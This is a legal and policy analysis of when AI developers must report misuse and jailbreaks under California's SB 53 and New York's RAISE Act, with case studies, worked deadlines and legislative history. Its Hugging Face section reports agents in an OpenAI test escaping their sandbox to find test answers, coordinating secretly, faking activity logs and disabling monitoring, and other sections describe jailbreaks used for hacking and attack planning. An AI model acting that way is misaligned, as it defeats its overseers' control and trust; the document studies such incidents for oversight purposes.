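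HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes an earlier case, from 2025, in which a criminal used Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Anthropic later said that humans "remained very much in the loop" in this campaign. That oversight alone would have kept it outside the provision on cyberattacks, had the law been in force. As attackers hand over more of the work to AI, the oversight condition will exclude fewer cases, and the $1 billion threshold will matter more.

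One of the ShinyHunters cases might have caused physical harm. The criminals claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. If they had used a jailbroken model to overload a charger and the fire had killed a family, the developer would probably still have had no duty to report the deaths. There would have been far fewer than 50 victims, and the loss-of-control category would not apply because the model would have been following its users' instructions.

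### The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak can also have large consequences without any reported victim. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters against dangerous hacking requests. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that the US government shut off access within days because of "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". A narrow jailbreak works only on some kinds of request, unlike a universal one, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

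The public accounts do not establish exactly what the alleged jailbreak achieved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that Fable 5's "cyber capabilities" reportedly prompted the suspension. This is compatible with the jailbreak explanation, since the government would have had little reason to worry about a jailbreak if the model were bad at hacking.

When the model came back, Anthropic said its filters were meant to block requests for malware and for tools that exploit security flaws, as well as searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find. Anthropic had also made the filters more cautious than those on its earlier models, blocking some harmless requests in order to let fewer dangerous ones through. The jailbreak therefore involved a protection that Anthropic had given unusual attention.

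Anthropic would still have had no duty to report the jailbreak to Cal OES. Fable 5 was probably large enough to be a frontier model, but no account describes a death, an injury or damage to property. That leaves the deception category, and nothing in the public accounts suggests the model hid anything from Anthropic. The government evidently thought the jailbreak created a serious risk, but risk alone does not make an incident reportable under either state's law.

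Researchers' jailbreaks usually come out the same way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model. They also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, already public techniques. These findings reveal a good deal about the models' weaknesses, but a researcher who only finds a jailbreak has not caused the harm that most parts of the definition require.

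### Boko Haram and the evidence of physical injury

Nobody appears to have publicly tied a particular death or injury in 2026 to a particular jailbreak. The closest evidence comes from Nigeria, where Boko Haram insurgents have used chatbots to plan attacks and build bombs.

Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that they used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. In sessions between 2023 and 2025, foreign trainers taught commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Former commanders told Juelich that their factions had also set up dedicated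 AI teams of five to 20 people, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

Arise TV's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* reports that the users disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects. In one case, the group turned to AI tools for help after a defensive trench stopped an assault on a military base. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's conclusion that AI had helped with planning attacks, repairing weapons and designing explosive devices, and that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards".

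These interviews are good evidence that the insurgents sought this help and often thought it useful, but weaker evidence of how many deaths it caused. Former fighters were describing events from memory, and an insurgent may not know whether a bomb worked better because of a chatbot's advice or because the bomb-maker had become more skilled. The OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary that makes a stronger claim, stating that the misuse "directly improved their operational capabilities" and enabled more effective attacks.

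Even if that summary is accurate, the bombs would not make this a critical safety incident, because conventional explosives are not on the statutory list of weapons. The provision on murder and assault does not apply either, because people planned and carried out the attacks.

There are other difficulties, but they don't need to be resolved while the weapons are conventional. Some of the training predates both laws, and some of the chatbots may have run on models below the compute threshold. With at least six companies' products in use, a developer might also struggle to establish that its own model had contributed to a given attack.

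According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, some former members said they were unequivocally willing to use chemical or biological weapons. If a faction obtained expert help with such a weapon and then used it, the case would pass the test that its bombs fail. Whether the incident met the definition would then depend on the number of casualties.

Other allegations of physical harm involve ChatGPT's ordinary users. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that by November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI, with claims including that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves or to hurt or kill others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model. The states blame a chatbot that pretends to be agreeable and compassionate, which is different from a user defeating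 its safeguards.

If the states are right, a lawyer might argue that OpenAI had lost control of a model that urged its users towards violence. If that argument succeeded, a single death would be enough to make the incident reportable. The argument is somewhat stronger than it would be after a jailbreak, because the harmful idea may have come from the model, but it is still weak. When a chatbot gives terrible advice in an ordinary conversation, its developer has not lost control of it in the usual sense and can still change it or switch it off.

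### Two invented chemical attacks

No real case tests the part of the definition that misuse fits best, so this example is hypothetical. A man jailbreaks a frontier model and asks it how to make a toxic gas. The model gives him a method, works out why his first batch failed and advises him on how to release the gas indoors. He releases it in a railway station and injures 60 people.

The first part of this story resembles a real case. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI. His message included redacted evidence that the company's model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a massively destructive chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that he received only an automated reply. SB 53 was not yet in force, but even if it had been, the company would not have had to tell the state, because nobody had used the guidance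 to hurt anyone.

The invented attack easily satisfies most of the elements. The model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon, so it does not matter that a person directed everything. The developer had made the model available, and harm of this kind was foreseeable. The exclusion for public information is unlikely to help the developer, because the model corrected the failed batch, which is more than repeating a published recipe. The attack also counts as a single incident, since it happened once and in one place.

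The developer must therefore report the attack if more than 50 of the 60 injuries were serious. If ten people had only sore eyes and went home the same day, 50 serious injuries would remain, one short of the threshold. SB 53 does not define a serious injury, so doctors and lawyers could disagree about borderline injuries.

If the station had better ventilation and the same attack injured 12 people, the developer would probably have no duty to report, even though the man used the same jailbreak, got the same advice, and the safeguards failed just as badly. It would have to report only if the release also caused more than $1 billion in property damage, or if a court adopted the wide reading, under which any harm from a catastrophic risk is enough.

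If the man had stolen the model's weights, run the model on his own computers and used its advice to injure the same 12 people, the developer would have had to report the incident, because the weights category requires only one injury.

The type of attack also matters. A jailbroken model might instead help the man open a valve at a chemical plant and release toxic gas that seriously injures 60 people. The developer could argue that a leak from a factory is not a chemical weapon, and that the man supervised the cyberattack himself. A regulator could reply that gas becomes a weapon when someone releases it to hurt people. The regulator's reading seems better, but neither law settles whether the gas counts as a weapon.

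### How officials read the threshold

The clearest statement from a California official concerns the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did not involve a jailbreak, because OpenAI had already switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking, but it is still relevant because officials had to decide how much harm the law requires.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software from public repositories. They used the flaw to move from machine to machine until they reached one with an internet connection, as KQED explains. They had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and they broke into its systems partly with stolen credentials.

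According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face discovered it and shut it down before OpenAI had connected it with the test. The attackers accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face said no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications were affected, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

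On 10 August a committee of the California legislature held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Three of the four categories support Snow's conclusion. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the categories for model weights and loss of control. The attack matches the conduct described in the catastrophic-risk category, since the models carried it out with no meaningful human oversight, but there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion.

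The deception category is harder. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the attack met all of its conditions, partly because public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Better evidence came in late August, after their article and Snow's testimony. According to Mission Local, an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs.

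Faking a log is a very clear example of deceiving a developer. To be reportable, the deception must also have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did, because the harm was so limited. But the category exists to cover deception that has not yet caused harm, so the limited damage should not settle the question. When hundreds of agents attack a real company together and falsify their records, that is some evidence that a much larger attack has become more likely. A developer in OpenAI's position would now have good reason to report, though a court might not require it.

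SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations probably does not cover the attack, although KQED gave it as another reason the attack was not reportable. The exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena point out that, as far as they knew, the test was not meant to involve an attack on a real company. If the attack had injured someone, its origin in an evaluation would not have exempted it from the loss-of-control category.

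Snow's statement deserves some weight because Cal OES receives the reports. But it is not a formal interpretation, and he is not reported to have explained which category he considered or why. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, seems to agree with him about the result. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. He would have had less reason to say this if he thought SB 53 already covered it.

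An agency that did not require a report about the real attack would be unlikely to require one about a similar attack carried out through a jailbreak. Suppose a customer had jailbroken OpenAI's public model and directed it to break into Hugging Face, with the same result. The harm would be just as limited, and the customer's directions would make the condition about human oversight harder to satisfy. If the customer, rather than the model, had hidden the activity, the deception category would not apply either.

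It has since emerged that AI systems from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website in May, before the attack on Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents. According to Boone's account of California's lawsuit, agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This discovery, which OpenAI disclosed in early October, may fit the deception category better. The definition includes subverting a developer's monitoring, but it also requires that the agents used deception and demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

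### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He brought claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

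The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint does not cite SB 53, and neither Xinhua nor Boone reports a claim under it. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over an "unlawful" practice that breaches another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under that law. The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. This resembles a breach of SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their published frameworks, but that requirement is separate from the duty to report incidents.

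Bonta's choice of claims doesn't establish that OpenAI had nothing to report, because prosecutors often choose the law that offers the easiest proof or the most useful remedy. He is seeking restitution, the surrender of profits, a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, and court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. The choice is consistent with Snow's view that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, but it is weak evidence for that view.

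OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and had strengthened its safeguards.

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI and then served the company with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to his office. The Attorney General says the company still refuses to provide detailed information about all of them.

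## When does the reporting deadline start, and what must the report say?

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of "discovering" it, and to New York within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has happened. Both deadlines depend on what the developer knows, not on when a user gets around a safeguard or even when somebody gets hurt, so a developer that never finds out its model helped with an attack never has to report it. The report can be very short, and after most jailbreaks it doesn't have to mention the safeguard that failed.

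### What starts the 15 days and the 72 hours

SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, does not define "discovering". A developer could argue that it only suspects an incident, and has not discovered one, until it confirms that its model contributed to the harm. A regulator could reply that a company with strong evidence has already discovered the incident, even if its engineers are still checking the details.

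The regulator has the better argument. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature found that warning public authorities promptly is essential. Fifteen days is also long enough to investigate in some depth, which suggests that the legislature expected developers to do so during that period rather than before it began. But a company that waited a few days for confirmation would have a respectable defence.

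New York's rule is more specific. In the reporting section published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours run from "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or from when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. If the two dates differ, the earlier almost certainly applies, although the section does not specify this. A developer will normally have grounds for a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination, so if it could wait for the determination, the reasonable-belief wording would rarely have any effect.

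New York's test also depends on the facts the developer has learned, so the 72 hours run even if its managers refuse to draw the obvious conclusion from what investigators have found. In California, the managers could argue that the deadline had not started.

Neither law specifies who within the company must know. A court would probably treat the company as knowing what an abuse investigator learned on the job, even if the investigator never told the legal department. Automated monitoring is a harder case, because a filter may flag a conversation about nerve agents and close the account without anyone reading it. The company has probably not "learned" anything at that point, and the flag wouldn't show whether anyone was injured.

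### The 24-hour rule for imminent danger

Both laws set a shorter deadline for emergencies, using the same words. Once a developer learns that a critical safety incident has put people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously injured, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

Oddly, the 24-hour rule applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident, and three of the four categories require that somebody has already suffered harm. Suppose a man jailbreaks a model, gets its help in making a nerve agent and tells it that he will release the agent at a concert tomorrow. The developer's staff read the conversation tonight. The danger is imminent, but nobody has been hurt, so the 24-hour rule probably does not apply. It might apply if the model had hidden the man's work from the developer, because the deception category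 does not require harm.

A court would have to ignore the definition of "critical safety incident" to read the rule more widely, even though a duty to warn is most useful before anyone is hurt. The rule still has some use as it stands, because a report made after the first injuries may help prevent more. A poisoner may have a second canister, or a cyberattack that has killed patients at one hospital may be spreading to others.

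The developer must make the disclosure "as required by law", which probably means following whatever procedure other laws set for such disclosures. The phrase could also mean that the duty exists only where another law already requires disclosure, but then the rule would add almost nothing.

Telling the police probably does not replace the report to Cal OES or the DFS office. A developer could argue that it does, because the ordinary reporting duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. But the 24-hour disclosure may go to a different body than the ordinary report, and neither law requires the police to pass on what they are told.

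### Why a developer may discover misuse late or never

After a jailbreak, the developer can see the conversation but not the harm, which happens somewhere else, perhaps weeks later. The victims of a poisoning, for example, can't tell that the poisoner used a chatbot. The police may never search his computer, and if they do, they may find that he used several companies' models. Even a developer that read the conversation and banned the account may not connect it with news of an attack in another state.

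The evidence may also disappear, because neither law requires a developer to keep the conversations of people it has banned. The laws require developers to keep for five years any information they redact from their published safety documents, but that requirement doesn't apply to users' accounts.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a developer can discover an attack late even when its own models carry it out while running on its own machines. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

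The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If somebody had died in the attack, lawyers could have argued at length about when OpenAI discovered the incident. The warnings before the attack would not have started either state's reporting period, because nobody would have died yet. But they would have made it harder for OpenAI to explain why it took so long to connect the attack with its own models.

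Ignorance delays the duty to report under both laws. Legislatures that want to cover careless ignorance often add words such as "or should have discovered", but neither state did. New York's reasonable-belief test covers a company that has the facts and ignores them, but not one that never looks for them.

Neither law directly requires a developer to look for incidents. A large developer has an indirect duty to do so, because it must publish a framework that covers "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" and then follow it. If a developer promised in its framework to compare banned accounts with reports of chemical attacks and never did so, it would break the law even if no attack had taken place.

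But the developer writes its own promise, and a vague promise is harder to break. New York is somewhat stricter because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" such incidents, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they don't have even this indirect duty.

### A worked example from 2027

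Suppose a man jailbreaks a frontier model and gets expert help making a toxic gas. The developer notices and bans his account on 1 March 2027. On 20 March he releases the gas and injures 60 people, more than 50 of them seriously. On 22 March the police give the developer facts that support a reasonable belief that its model helped him and that the injuries were that severe. On 25 March the developer confirms from its own records that the model helped him.

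The developer would have to report the attack to both states even if it happened in Ohio. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, and neither law limits the reporting duty to harm within its own state.

| Date | Event | New York report due | California report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Developer bans the account | No report due | No report due |
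| 20 March | Gas injures 60 people | No deadline yet | No deadline yet |
| 22 March | Police give the developer the facts | 25 March | 6 April, if strong evidence amounts to "discovering" |
| 25 March | Developer confirms the link | Still 25 March | 9 April, if "discovering" requires confirmation |

The ban on 1 March does not start either period, because nobody has been hurt yet and there is no critical safety incident to discover. This is true even if the developer banned the man because he was asking how to gas people. The attack on 20 March creates the incident, but the developer does not yet know that its model was involved.

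New York's reporting period begins on 22 March, when the police tell the developer the facts. If they call at 10 a.m., the report is due by 10 a.m. on 25 March. The developer may not confirm the link until a few hours after that, in which case it must report what it reasonably believes. If the period started only with a formal determination, it would run from 25 March to 28 March.

California's deadline depends on what "discovering" means. If strong evidence is enough, the 15 days begin on 22 March and end on 6 April. If the developer must have confirmed the link, they begin on 25 March and end on 9 April. A court could conceivably go further than the wording suggests and hold that the developer should have recognised its former user's plan in the news on 20 March, which would make the report due on 4 April.

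These differences are small because the developer in the example investigates quickly. If the developer took until 30 April to confirm the link, its California report would be due on 15 May on the reading that "discovering" means confirming, and on 6 April on the other reading. Its New York report would still be due on 25 March. A developer could therefore postpone its California deadline under the first reading by investigating slowly, which is another reason to doubt that reading.

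A slow investigation isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. Anthropic spent ten days responding to the spying campaign that used Claude Code. That is within California's 15-day reporting deadline but more than three times as long as New York allows.

The number of serious injuries can also change when the reports are due. Suppose hospitals had classed only 45 of the injuries as serious on 22 March, and the developer learned of a fifty-first on 2 April, after some patients got worse. On the narrow reading of the catastrophic-risk category, the attack would not have been a critical safety incident until then. The New York report would be due on 5 April and the California report on 17 April, even though the developer had known about its model's part in the attack for over a week.

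The 24-hour rule applies separately. If the developer hears from the police on 22 March that the man is still free and has more gas, it has until 23 March to disclose the incident to an appropriate authority. If it instead learns about the remaining gas only on 25 March, when it rereads his old conversations, it has until 26 March. The disclosure could then be valuable, since the police may not know about that gas.

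### What a report must contain

The reporting mechanism in each state must include the same four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Both laws technically impose this list on the agencies that build the reporting mechanisms. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) treats the four items as required contents of a report, but the practical result is the same.

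None of the items requires the developer to describe the safeguard that failed. After the gas attack, the developer could give the date and say that its model had provided expert help with a chemical weapon that seriously injured more than 50 people, and that the incident did not involve internal use. It would not have to mention the jailbreak, how it worked, whether it still worked, or that the developer had banned the man almost three weeks earlier. It could volunteer all of this in the short statement, but a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

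A report in the deception category would reveal more about safeguards, because the developer would have to explain how the model subverted the developer's controls or monitoring to show why the incident qualified. The definitions of the other categories don't include the state of the safeguards, so the developer need not describe it when giving the reasons an incident qualified.

The question about internal use does not identify misuse either, because the answer would be "no" both for a customer's jailbreak and for an accident involving a customer who did nothing wrong.

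Neither law describes the four items as a complete list, so an agency could ask for more on its form. Cal OES's public reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The page does not list the portal's questions, so it does not show whether Cal OES asks about safeguards.

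If Cal OES does ask, it may have trouble insisting on an answer. SB 53 lets it make regulations about equivalent federal rules, but gives it no general power to add to what developers must report. New York's DFS office has broader power under the RAISE Act. The bill published by the New York State Senate authorises the office to make rules and to consider additional reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". The office could use this power to require an account of the failed safeguard, but only for events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

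Some of this is still undecided in California too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, includes the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape the state's approach for years. Triage will be difficult if the reports contain only the four items, because officials will want to know whether other people can still use the same jailbreak.

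### Amended reports and reports from the public

Under both laws, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but does not have to. This matters more in New York, where a report written within 72 hours is likely to be incomplete. If the developer in the example found on 10 April that the same jailbreak worked on its newest model, it would not have to tell either state. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but both laws make an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which might well cover an incomplete first report.

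Members of the public can report incidents through the same mechanisms, and they have no deadline. Their reports could be useful in misuse cases, because a victim, a doctor or a police officer may know about the harm before the developer does. But an outsider will often struggle to explain why an incident qualifies, because they would need to know which model the attacker used, whether its training had passed the computing threshold and what help it gave.

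A report from a member of the public does not start the developer's reporting period unless the developer hears about it. Both laws let officials pass reports to other parts of government, but neither provides for passing them to the developer. If a doctor told Cal OES on 21 March that the attacker had boasted of using a particular chatbot, the developer might not find out until the police called the next day.

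### Penalties for failing to report

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

A frontier developer too small to count as "large" has the same reporting deadlines as OpenAI, but neither law penalizes it for missing them. Such a company might be a start-up that has raised enough money to train a very large model but has few customers so far, and a jailbreak of its model could be just as dangerous.

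California's Attorney General might still sue such a company under the Unfair Competition Law, since SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. The company would argue that the legislature deliberately limited penalties to large developers, and a court might well agree.

The fine is modest even for a large developer. A first violation could cost a company with revenues of just over $500 million at most about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Both laws penalise a failure to report "as required", so filing late is a violation, as is not filing at all, but neither law increases the fine for each day of delay. New York's legislature set a daily penalty of $1,000 for large developers that fail to file a separate statement about their ownership and contact details, so it probably did not intend a daily penalty for late incident reports.

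To win a late-reporting case, a state's attorney general would have to prove when the developer discovered the incident or, in New York, when it learned the relevant facts. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's records. California's Attorney General alleges in the complaint against OpenAI that his subpoenas had produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

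Employees may be a better source. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who tell the Attorney General that the developer has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. This protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The RAISE Act has no matching provision, though other employment laws may protect people who report violations in New York.

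## Why do the laws wait for harm instead of covering failed safeguards?

Earlier versions of these laws would have required developers to report some jailbreaks that had harmed no one. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included such a rule, as did the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. SB 53 had no such rule by July 2025, and amendments that September further narrowed its definition of a critical safety incident to meet opponents' concerns. New York then replaced its own wording with California's.

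### SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text of SB 1047, required developers to tell the Attorney General about safety incidents within 72 hours. An incident counted if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by any of these means:

- a model acting on its own, "other than at the request of a user";
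- the theft, malicious use, release or escape of a model's weights;
- the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls";
- unauthorised use of a model "to cause or materially enable critical harm".

Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks and crimes. It also included other grave harms of similar severity. Developers had to report an increase in the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred.

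The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed that June, had almost the same list of incidents as SB 1047. It covered the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" and "unauthorized use of a frontier model" if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Unlike SB 1047, it did not require that the unauthorised use cause or enable critical harm.

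The RAISE Act's phrase "demonstrable evidence" also suits jailbreaks better than SB 1047's "demonstrably increases". Finding a jailbreak does not make a model more dangerous, so under SB 1047 a developer could have argued that the discovery had not increased the risk. That argument fails under the RAISE Act, because the discovery is evidence that the risk was higher than the developer had thought.

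Refusal training and filters are technical controls, and a system for banning users is probably an administrative one. Neither bill defined a "critical" failure, but a jailbreak that produced only a rude joke would hardly have counted as one. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck thought New York's qualifiers raised the bar for reporting. She also noted that the bill required action "even in the absence of confirmed harm".

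The two bills differed more in their penalties. SB 1047's main fine, a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that concealed a harmless jailbreak would mostly have risked a court order. New York's bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, even if no one was harmed.

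### Which jailbreaks New York's 2025 wording would have caught

New York's 2025 bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a crime with "no meaningful human intervention". To be reportable, a jailbreak therefore had to show an increased risk of such harm. The table applies that test to the cases described earlier, assuming each model was large enough for the bill to cover it.

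| Case | 2025 RAISE Act | Enacted laws | What changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak giving step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, which a researcher reported to SpaceXAI | Probably reportable | Not reportable | Nobody used the instructions |
| Invented chemical attack, 12 injured | Reportable | Probably not | Too few injuries for the enacted threshold |
| Espionage through Claude Code | Probably reportable | Not reportable | A greater risk was enough in 2025 |
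| Jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | Arguable | Not reportable | Whether the failure was "critical" |
| Boko Haram's use of chatbots for bombs | Probably not | Not reportable | No change: conventional weapons |
| Swindler who takes a few million dollars | Not reportable | Not reportable | No change: far from $1 billion |

The chemical cases are the clearest. A safeguard against weapons advice had failed, and the advice could help somebody kill a great many people.

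The Claude Code case is closer. The operators' supervision probably keeps that campaign outside the enacted definition, but that supervision would have mattered less in 2025, when the developer had to consider what the campaign revealed about future attacks. Spies had defeated Claude's refusal training and got Claude to do most of the work of breaking into real organisations. That is fair evidence that a more autonomous and destructive attack had become more likely. Anthropic could have replied that a handful of break-ins falls far short of $1 billion in damage.

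Neither version would have covered the swindler, although the 2025 bill's sponsors had such people in mind. Their argument for the bill, on the New York State Senate's website, mentions scams originating in Cambodia that used American AI models.

The older wording would also have led to earlier reports. In the worked example from 2027, the developer bans a man on 1 March and he releases toxic gas on 20 March. If its staff had realized at the time of the ban that the model had given him expert help, the 2025 bill would have required a report by 4 March, 16 days before the attack.

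Developers could have exploited the 2025 bill's exclusion for harm by "an intervening human actor", which describes every jailbreaker. The exclusion did not apply if three conditions were all met: the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. Jailbreaks fit the last condition well, since a stronger safeguard might have stopped them. But a developer could have argued that a mass poisoning, though possible, was not a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot.

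New York's legislators added most of that protection while considering the bill. An earlier State Senate print required only that the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". It also covered crimes that a model committed with "limited human intervention", wording that the final bill changed to "no meaningful human intervention".

### How SB 53 changed between July and September 2025

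The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53 twice. Its first analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the July version of the bill, which already had the four categories of incident that are now law. None of them covered the failure of a safeguard. The second, which the committee prepared for a hearing on 11 September, describes nearly the final wording.

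| Element | July 2025 | September 2025 | Effect on misuse cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or theft | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" | A criminal can steal a model and strip out its safeguards, and the developer need not report until someone gets hurt |
| Cyberattacks | "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | The model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Writing malware for a hacker no longer counts |
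| Other crimes | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful" oversight, intervention or supervision | A criminal who supervises the model closely takes the case outside the law |
| Adding up harm | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" | A campaign against many victims may no longer count as a whole |
| Casualties | More than 100 | More than 50 | More weapons attacks count |
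| Loss of control | Death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Death or injury only | An agent that escapes its user and destroys data no longer counts here |
| Deception | No need to show greater risk | Must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Hiding minor misuse from the developer no longer counts |
| Models covered | All of a large developer's foundation models | Frontier models only | Misuse of smaller models no longer counts |

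Some changes narrowed the law, but the legislature also broadened it by halving the casualty threshold. If a jailbroken model gave expert help with an attack that seriously injured 60 people, the attack would have been too small to report in July but would be reportable now.

Most of the changes made misuse harder to cover, particularly in combination. For example, criminals used Claude to steal and ransom data. Some of the models they used were probably too small to be frontier models, but that would not have mattered under the July text if Anthropic had trained at least one model above the compute threshold. Claude's assistance in the cyberattacks would have been enough, and a gang's thefts from many companies could have counted as one scheme. The main obstacle would have been the $1 billion threshold. Under the enacted text, the developer can also dispute the size of the model, the degree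 of human oversight and the number of incidents.

Safeguards still matter to the deception category, but only if the model deceives its developer about them. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, a press release from September 2025, gives the example of controls that stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon. If, during routine testing, the developer catches the model lying about how well those controls work, and the lie materially increases the risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it. The developer does not have to report if the controls fail without the model lying.

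The example also supports reading the exclusion for evaluations narrowly, since Wiener's office evidently thought deception during routine testing could be reportable.

### New York adopts California's definition

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. She had already agreed with lawmakers to narrow its scope, according to Pluribus News' *Hochul signs AI safety bill*. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) found that the governor's amendments brought the act closer to SB 53.

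Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the original bill, introduced the replacement text in January. The new text (New York State Assembly, 2026) keeps the original deadline and reasonable-belief test but adopts California's four categories, so it covers far fewer events than the legislature first chose.

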